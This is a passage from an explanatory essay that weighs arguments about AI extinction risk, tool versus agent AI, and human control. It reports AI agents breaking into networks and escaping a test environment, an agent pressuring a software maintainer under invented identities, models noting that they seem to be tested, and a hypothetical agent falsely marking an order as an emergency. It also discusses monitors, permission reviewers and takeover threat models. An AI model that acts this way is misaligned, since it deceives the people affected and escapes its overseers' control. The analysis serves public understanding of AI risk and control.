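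Other targets are easier to reach, and AISI has tested how well models can attack them. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. An important limitation is that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentions.

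By May, according to AISI, a newer version of the same model had taken over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also became the first model to complete a simulation called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This result matters more for the RAND requirement because Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains. Such systems run pumps, valves and turbines. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework.

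These results show quick progress at breaking in, but that is only part of control. An intruder who can open a valve at a chemical plant might cause a deadly accident. To run the plant for months, the intruder would also have to buy supplies, replace worn parts and get the staff to follow orders.

Robots could one day do some of that work. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots might eventually be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. They mean robots that move freely, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do very little harm by comparison. They also say many problems remain before general-purpose robots become practical. One of their worst cases is an attack on the ports of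 Los Angeles and Long Beach with hijacked vehicles and drones, which would put a million people at risk and disrupt a third of American container shipping. Such an attack would be a national disaster but would come nowhere near causing human extinction.

The robots they worry about most are still scarce. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing his humanoid robot, Optimus, to consumers, and such robots do not yet build one another.

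### The argument over laboratories

In the same CNN story, Soares and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argue with Eric Xing over whether an AI could get a deadly virus made. Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, also has a doctorate in microbiology.

Larsen thinks an AI could trick someone into making and releasing the virus, since many researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests that it might not need to trick anyone and could use an automated laboratory instead. Xing replies that having an idea for a virus is much easier than making one that works. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where temperature, order and surroundings all matter and one misplaced piece makes the model collapse. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. He adds that anyone can find blueprints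 for chemical weapons online, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies.

History gives Xing some support. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it was willing to commit mass murder. Its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, a tiny fraction of the number its leaders had hoped to kill.

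Recent research also gives Larsen and Soares some support. Walsh cites an experiment in which Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses and a commercial laboratory made them, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. Similar work by Stanford and the Arc Institute in 2025 produced viruses that infect only bacteria. Scientists chose the project and checked the results, so the AI did not work alone. But the work shows that whoever designs a virus does not need to own a laboratory, so Xing's obstacles depend a good deal on how carefully suppliers check their customers. Automated laboratories, in which software picks the experiments and robots carry them out, already exist, though people stock, repair and supervise them.

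The two sides are partly talking about different machines. Larsen says he can easily imagine a currently deployed AI fooling someone "if it was much smarter and more strategic", so he concedes that today's AI isn't. Soares worries about a system that can "start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes". Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates on it.

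Xing's argument is stronger for present systems, because every step that Soares describes needs abilities or equipment that no system yet has. Neither man can show much about a superintelligence. A list of things that defeat people doesn't tell us what would defeat something far more capable, and our failure to imagine its methods isn't evidence that it would have any. Russell told the news agency AFP, Prothom Alo's source, that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. That is a good reason to be humble about any such list, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would succeed, since humans have also failed at many things that chimpanzees never thought of.

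### Persuasion and concealment

An AI that can't act physically can get people to act for it if it is persuasive enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares current models with people who persuade professionally or in competition. Summerfield, a co-author, had criticised loose evidence of scheming in AI.

Volunteers in Britain rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

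Compared with the control group, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the policy, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any moment in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from delivering more information faster than from any special skill at manipulation.

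In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is closer to the RAND requirement, because people acted on what they had read. But it is still very different from persuading someone to commit a crime, since giving to a children's charity is easy and respectable, and donors didn't have to keep it secret for a year. The experiments also tested only text, and a person on the telephone can't take in 294 words at once.

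However, an AI might not need to persuade anyone to support its real purpose. GTG-1002's operators fooled Claude by splitting an attack into tasks that each looked innocent, and an AI could do the same to people. A courier, for example, could deliver a parcel without knowing what it was for. But the agent in AISI's tests that used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer failed because the maintainer refused.

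The record on concealment is mixed too. Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' break-ins, while Hugging Face caught its intruders within days. These were brief attacks on computers, which leave few traces that outsiders would notice. A scheme that involved factories would be harder to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions exposed production that had long been hidden from inspectors. An AI that followed the RAND greenhouse scenario would need to make far more gas and escape notice for longer.

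### Continuing without people

Today's AI is weakest on the last requirement. The RAND researchers wrote that if enough people died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". Data centres need people to repair the electricity grid and deliver fuel for emergency generators. Their chips wear out, and the factories that make replacements rely on suppliers in many countries.

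A program that can copy itself does not escape this problem, because every copy still needs a working power grid. AISI has tested models on the separate skills that self-copying would require, such as renting computing power and moving a model's files to a new machine. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, two leading models succeeded on more than 60 per cent of such tasks. AISI thought a real-world attempt would be unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try without being asked. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* rightly lists autonomous replication among the warning signs of loss of control.

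Soares thinks robots could eventually remove this dependence. Once they can build power stations and the factories that make more robots, he says, humanity silently crosses a "point of no return", after which people can no longer insist on turning the machines off. That would require an industrial economy that runs without people, and no country has anything like it.

Because today's AI depends on people, a system that needs electricity to finish its task has an instrumental reason to keep alive the people who provide it, although instrumental goals are usually cited as a reason for machines to remove people. This argument fails for a system whose only aim is extinction, or one that doesn't plan that far ahead, but it covers most goals that anyone would actually give a machine.

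The requirement is stricter in some of the three RAND scenarios than in others. After an epidemic, an attacker would have to keep working to reach the survivors. In the greenhouse gas scenario, the AI would need to last only until it had released enough gas, because these potent gases would stay in the air and keep heating the planet for hundreds or thousands of years.

### Is there a deadline?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such dangers, replied to the RAND study a month after it came out. It objected that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. It mainly objected that the researchers had pictured a single campaign to kill everyone, when those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about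 0.013 per cent of the country's 9 million people.

On this view, an AI would only have to take control from people permanently, and it would not need to be aiming for extinction at that stage. It could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time, or let it happen as a side effect of something else.

The example is grimmer than it looks from the Observatory's figures. In the years after the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, using Dutch population records and the help of Dutch officials. No one could have told from the number of people who died in the conquest what the conquerors would do with their power. But Germany had an army in the country in 1940, and the occupation relied on people at every stage. An AI would need some equivalent of soldiers and clerks before anyone had reason to surrender to it.

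The reply weakens three of the four RAND requirements. An AI that already had control would not need to hide, could decide to cause extinction late or never, and could keep people working until it had machines to replace them. It would still need control over physical systems, or over people who control them. The Observatory is right that this requires less than killing 8.3 billion people at once. The reply arguably changes the subject from extinction to loss of control, but if that loss were permanent, people would have no say in whether extinction followed.

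Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, has since worked on a gradual loss of control, much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux describes their mathematical model of how groups make decisions, to which they gradually add AI. They found that people can lose their influence when automation removes them from a decision, when AI systems in effect become voting members of the group, or when AI decides which options people see.

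Boudreaux considers the last of these the subtlest. Suppose a town council has 40 possible sites for a new hospital and asks a program for a shortlist of three. The councillors debate and vote freely, but they can't choose a site the program left out, and they may never know it was a candidate. Thousands of sensible decisions like this could leave no person really deciding anything. Boudreaux thinks this could become irreversible, because people would have lost the skills to take over again and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly. The AI systems in charge would also have to agree to give power back.

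The model shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is happening. It also gives people something to measure, such as how often they overrule an AI's recommendation. The Observatory doesn't claim that present systems could take control either. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

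### How far do the two sides agree?

Claim (d) is widely accepted. Russell, Coxon and Hubinger accept it, since their fears of extinction are about later systems. Soares and Larsen describe machines far more capable than any in use, and Xing and Walsh doubt even those.

In September 2026 Amodei said that within months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over" the internet through a network of infected machines. The Los Angeles Times reports that such an attack could do billions of dollars' worth of damage and kill people if it reached power grids, water systems or transport, but might not threaten humanity's survival. Some experts consider even such an attack far-fetched, because the internet is so divided.

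Opinions still differ. Business Today describes a discussion at MIT Technology Review in which one contributor saw no realistic way for AI's present abilities to cause extinction, while another was more cautious, noting that some developments once dismissed as speculative had become plausible. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist on the board that advises the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts that AI amplifies the risk of nuclear war but thinks the material danger still lies in the weapons themselves. In the RAND scenario of an attack with an engineered disease, people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack.

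The agreement is better supported for some requirements than for others. Nobody disputes that AI depends on people to keep the power on, and that alone is enough to support claim (d) in most scenarios. The tests of 2026 show that AI can argue well and break into a network, so the claim should not depend on AI lacking those abilities. RAND notes in its work on emergency preparedness that even specialists in loss of control have no clear consensus on which abilities would lead to it.

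Vermeer's reassurance applies only to today's AI. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four requirements, "perhaps even unintentionally", and notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

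## Can AI be kept as a tool?

Vermeer notes that developers are making AI more autonomous, but Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested that they don't have to. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which Soares now leads under another name. He thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI that gives advice and leaves the action to people.

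### Systems that only advise

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve.

He explained the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually write this second step separately, so they can choose the summary instead of the action. *Tools versus agents*, an early reply, illustrates the appeal of this with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all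 diseases, and a person who reads the list can reject the first.

Karnofsky expected the objection that a system may have to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

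Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that the summary is harder than it sounds. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists can refuse the advice but may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as promised. And if the system is scored on whether its forecasts come true, it could earn full marks by forecasting that a shop will fail and thereby persuading the owner to give up.

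Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software works as a tool. Computers allocate memory, cars correct a skid, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without waiting for human approval. These are fair counterexamples, although such programs do one narrow job whose limits their designers know.

Language models have since supported Karnofsky on an important point, because they acquired a very wide range of skills by learning to predict text, without first becoming agents. But they have also made his second step very easy to replace.

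### From answers to actions

Suppose the manager of a small pharmacy asks a model every morning what to reorder. She pastes in the stock list, reads the answer, crosses out anything odd and types the order into the wholesaler's website. Used this way, the model is a tool. After two months she has hardly crossed anything out, so her nephew writes a short program to save her the trouble. It sends the model the stock list with the usual question, turns the answer into an order and submits it. It then adds the wholesaler's reply to the text and asks the model what to do next.

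The model still only answers questions, but the model and the program together are an agent, because each answer has an effect that shapes the next answer.

The wholesaler replies that an asthma inhaler is in short supply and that it will fill only emergency orders. The model's answer is to mark the order as an emergency. The program ticks the box and the inhalers arrive, while a pharmacy across town with a real emergency gets none. If the manager had read that answer on her screen, she would probably have called the wholesaler instead.

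The company that trained the model had no part in this change. Designing a model to answer questions therefore doesn't keep it a tool unless the developer also controls what customers connect to the answers. The nephew was not especially reckless. Karnofsky would have let people drop a step of review once it had proved reliable, and this one had looked reliable for two months.

### Why people choose agents

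The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will keep making changes like the nephew's, because agents are more useful than tools. One reason is speed. If a job takes 300 steps and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, the checking takes 100 minutes however fast the model is, so a competitor who skips it finishes first.

Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out. Imagine a water pipe with 1,000 sections, one of which leaks. A pressure test at any joint shows which side the leak is on. Someone who chooses each joint to halve the remaining stretch needs at most 10 tests. Someone given results from randomly chosen joints, without repeats, needs about 670 on average. Choosing what to test is already a kind of action, and it may have side effects, such as cutting off a street's water.

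The argument about learning is weaker than the one about speed. If an adviser recommended the 10 tests and an engineer ran them, the engineer would find the leak just as reliably. But human approval becomes a serious obstacle when a system learns from thousands or millions of trials.

Google's data centres went through the change that Branwen describes. At first, a DeepMind system recommended settings for the cooling equipment and operators applied them. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) reports that the operators found this too laborious, so Google let the system adjust the equipment itself. The system discards actions it is unsure about, separate software checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the operators can take over at any time. Branwen was right about the direction of change, but the operators kept control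 even though they no longer approved each step.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a way to get most of the benefit of superintelligence without a single powerful agent. In this model, people combine many AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a machine part or checking the design. A translation service could surpass every human translator without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given. Together, the services could do whatever people feared or hoped a superintelligence would do, including developing new services and, as one product among many, agents.

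Drexler also answers the worry about manipulative advice. An AI adviser rewarded for how well a farmer's year turns out can earn more reward by skewing its forecasts so that he plants the crop it favours. If developers reward it only for predicting what each crop would yield if planted, skewing a forecast can only lower its reward. This improves on Karnofsky's sketch, but the farmer plants only one crop, so nobody ever checks the forecast for the other. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

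He thinks competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, since people can set the direction while machines do the fast work. He acknowledges that AI services would bring many risks, could help someone build a dangerous agent, and might together behave like an agent in ways that need more study. The pharmacy's program is a small example, because someone created an agent by connecting the model to the ordering website, neither of which was an agent on its own.

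### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest recent case that people will stay in control of AI. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They see it as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and they think this requires no drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

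Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence assume that growing capability gives AI systems growing power, and that sufficiently powerful systems escape control. They tend to think nothing can stop capability from leading to power, so they concentrate on aligning the systems they expect to become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to grow indefinitely but think people can prevent it from leading to power. A system gets access to money, machinery or patients only if someone grants it, and organisations grant such access slowly.

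In an earlier review of about 50 uses of prediction software, in areas such as crime and child protection, they found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think this is largely because errors in complex models are hard to spot. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The case supports their point about hidden errors, but it is weak evidence of caution, because hospitals were already using the tool when the errors were found.

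They also see the market as a check. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write, and they point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Similarly, a robot that took orders too literally, and stole paper clips because someone had asked for them quickly, would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory.

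Narayanan and Kapoor do not want people to approve every step. They say that in most cases the approver would become a rubber stamp, or the whole arrangement would lose out to a less safe competitor, which is close to Branwen's view. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering:

- audits before and during use
- alarms that call a person when behaviour looks unusual
- automatic cut-outs
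- actions that people can reverse
- "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its job requires

The pharmacy could apply least privilege by letting the program order only usual quantities of usual medicines and sending everything else, including the emergency box, to the manager. She might then check a dozen orders a month instead of several hundred. By this reference's definition, the program would still be an agent, because nobody decides what to do with most of its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor would call it a tool under control. Part of the disagreement over whether AI can remain a tool comes from these two uses of the word.

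### What could get past these checks

The most serious reply is that a system may gain power before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks arise mainly in deployment, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis as a long causal chain from capability to impact. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access to its servers during a test, without any organisation granting it. Ordinary defences worked in the end, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but safety then depended on the victim's security rather than on slow adoption.

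The market also penalises a harmful product only if somebody connects the harm to it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this failed with social media, where harm is hard to trace to any one company. They also admit that whole industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by cutting corners until regulators stopped them. A car crash is easy to trace to the product, but two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. The essay also leaves out military AI, where a government may accept risks that no business would.

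Earlier tests may miss a system that behaves well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and note that developers can look for it by inspecting a system's internal workings and using other AI. Their view is reasonable for present models, since researchers have repeatedly found them misbehaving. But a clean test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere when the model's output often includes remarks that it seems to be in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

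The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the dangers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) reports his objection that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede there that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. To counter misuse, they rely instead on strengthening the targets, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They estimate that restricting access to models would gain at most a few months, because freely available models are close behind the restricted ones.

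*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, but why the essay is popular has no bearing on whether its argument is right.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to check. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading anyone to act against their own interest. The experiment in which AI raised far more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did comes close to refuting the second prediction. But they had already objected to an earlier study because people often give to charity voluntarily, so the prediction has not yet been refuted. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out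 of the box in 2025 or 2026. As Bryson complains, people now give agents their passwords and credit cards, but that does not prove the agents work reliably.

### Limiting autonomy on purpose

Other researchers doubt that markets and slow adoption will be enough and want developers to impose a limit deliberately.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes the most ambitious version. The paper argues that a dangerous agent combines understanding, goals and the means to act, and it recommends building a system with only understanding, called Scientist AI. One part would devise theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Current language models learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. A Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to be explained,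 so it would take a sentence in its data as something somebody said, without assuming it was true.

It could help scientists directly, and it could also act as a guard on agents. Suppose an agent at a hospital wants to delete a folder, and the guard must stop any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. The guard has three theories about the folder:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
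|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds old log files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| A backup program uses the folder | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| The folder holds current patient records | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |

The total risk is 2.29 per cent, so the guard stops the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed the deletion.

Limiting the risk of each step doesn't keep the risk of the whole job within the same limit. Suppose a guard blocks any step with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance. The guard would allow every step, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 60 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the guard would have to block any step with a risk above roughly 1 in 10,000, which would also block many harmless steps.

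Weighing many theories also takes more computing than producing one answer, and nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match the best language models. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Customers who want work done would still have a reason to buy an agent. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, but a user could give it one and run it in a loop, as the nephew did with his model.

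Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face would instead limit what people build around a model. Their paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), published more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow with the control they give up. It distinguishes five levels, which the table applies to the pharmacy.

| Level | What the model decides | At the pharmacy |
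|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It writes a summary of the stock for the manager |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | It sends a message to orders or to complaints |
| Tool caller | Which function to run, and with what details | It fills in the medicine and the quantity |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | It reads the wholesaler's refusal and tries again |
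| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to order from a supplier nobody connected it to |

They object to the last level, where the system can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance, and favour partly autonomous systems that people can override. How much people would give up depends on the limits. Programming agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, so a ban on that alone would remove some of the most widely used agents. If developers may keep such agents inside a closed test environment, much less would be lost, but safety would then depend on the environment, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.

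*AI Must Not Be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by Tosin Adewumi and colleagues, proposes a different limit. It sorts autonomous AI into three levels and rejects the highest, which this reference calls genuine autonomy, where a system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The rule would restrict companies little today, and prevent little, because customers generally want agents to pursue the customers' goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got their goal from OpenAI, so the rule would not have applied to them unless its requirement for human oversight covered every step toward that goal.

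### What companies and users do

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, or extending their use beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported that AI of any kind, not just agents, had any effect on their company's operating earnings was flat at 37 per cent.

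Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the flat earnings as a sign that impact lags behind capability, as it did with electricity. They also have evidence that agents are still unreliable at open-ended work. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 on two case studies of agents doing AI research. In the study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

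The growth in adoption is harder for them to explain. If the market quickly punished companies for poorly controlled agents, companies would presumably wait for better results before expanding their use of agents. Many seem willing to expand first, perhaps because they fear falling behind. However, the survey doesn't show how much authority these agents have, and a company's willingness to let an agent sort invoices doesn't show how cautious it would be with riskier work.

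Figures on approval come mostly from Anthropic, which sells agents and sees how people use them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to move from approving steps to watching and stepping in, which is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it works only while someone is watching. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes leaving research agents to read thousands of papers while he walked in the hills. Clark is not a typical user, however, and reading papers is fairly safe work.

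Users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The company worried that people had stopped reading the requests, so it built an automatic reviewer to make many of the decisions. In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overreached.

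The 93 per cent figure could come from careful users as well as careless ones. If 7 requests in 100 are bad, a user who refuses only those 7 approves 93 per cent, but so does a user who refuses 7 at random and catches only about one bad request in 14. To tell the two apart, a company would have to mix fake but harmful-looking requests in with the real ones and count how many of the fakes its users refuse.

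## If AI cannot do it yet, is there time to act later?

Claim (e), that the matter can wait, usually rests on claim (d), that present systems could not wipe out humanity. The best-known version is a joke Andrew Ng made in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

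Ng had a reasonable point about wasted effort. Richards and colleagues argue that the unknowns increase as we look further ahead, until planning around a forecast becomes impractical. Air traffic rules written in 1850, before airplanes existed, would probably have regulated balloons.

Russell replies in *Human Compatible* (2019) that preparation has to start before the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait until year 49 to start work. His own Mars comparison is a project to move humanity there without considering what anyone will breathe. That comparison is closer to the real situation, because companies are openly trying to build machines that surpass people.

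The asteroid example makes Russell's case look a little easier to make than it is, because nobody can predict when, or even whether, a dangerous AI will exist the way astronomers can calculate an orbit. Still, not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait. A sceptic who wants to wait has to believe that a clear warning will come early enough to prepare, and that people will act on it.

### Pascal's wager

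Richards and colleagues compare the case for early action to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. They say anyone who accepted this reasoning for AI should want to stop all AI research now, or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers want neither and so, at some level, see extinction as a remote prospect. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, a real danger that gets little money because it is improbable.

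The wager fails because it assumes an infinite loss, but the case for preparing doesn't need one. A 1 per cent chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 83 million lives, while a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of about eight. The disagreement is therefore about the probability, which nobody knows how to calculate. Researchers' behaviour is weak evidence of that probability because, as Coxon said, competition may keep them working despite their fears.

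The asteroid comparison also partly supports early action. NASA has spent decades cataloguing near-Earth asteroids and has found more than 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre across. People can safely give the danger a low priority partly because astronomers started looking early.

### The Checkpoints Argument

A better defence of waiting is that people will have several chances to stop on the way to a dangerous system. Pinker's version is the shortest. If someone imagines an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off, he writes, the solution is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

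1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

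Conclusion: people can prevent a superintelligence from threatening humanity's existence by making the right decisions at these points.

Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve people for as long as it depends on them, which would be until machines ran everything from mining to chip factories. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, they say, and each major step towards such an economy would give people time to reconsider. A superintelligence might manipulate people into building what it needs, so they propose training people and developing software now to counter manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails.

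They also argue that intelligence is not what makes one species wipe out another. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill about three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example is a good reply to the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but it is a problem for the rest of their case, because the plants caused a mass extinction without hunting anything or intending harm.

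Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that people *can* prevent the disaster, not that they probably will, as claim (e) requires. For example, many smokers die of smoking despite having had many chances to quit.

Several checkpoints help less if the same thing could make people fail to stop a dangerous project at all of them. Suppose there are five, and people have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project at each. If the chances are independent, the project passes all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose competition between companies is equally likely to be fierce or mild. If it is fierce, people have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project at each checkpoint, and if it is mild, 90 per cent. The average for each checkpoint is still 50 per cent, but the project now passes all five about 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵).

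### Before and after a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints after it exists, in which they have little confidence. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. They think it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

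This reasoning relies heavily on a definition. A machine can be far better than people at planning and still need a power station, and Xing's complaint about "handwaving" applies here too. But the objection to relying on an off switch doesn't depend on superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" OpenAI's staff did notice misbehaviour before the Hugging Face attack, but didn't understand it. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about misuse. Switching a system off also becomes more disruptive once hospitals and power grids depend on it.

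Some of the later checkpoints might come earlier. Governments could connect ordinary AI to their weapons, and companies could use it to automate much of the economy, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If a superintelligence then arrived, people would already have made those decisions.

That leaves the decision whether to build one, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising checkpoint. It works only if developers can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and if everyone able to build it agrees not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either condition would be met. New models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. Experts who can't agree on whether a model is dangerous are unlikely to agree on stopping it, especially when stopping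 costs money. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

Pinker's "don't build one" is sound advice, but it assumes a single builder who knows what he is building. The advice could still work if progress were slow enough for people to see the danger coming and negotiate.

### How fast is AI improving?

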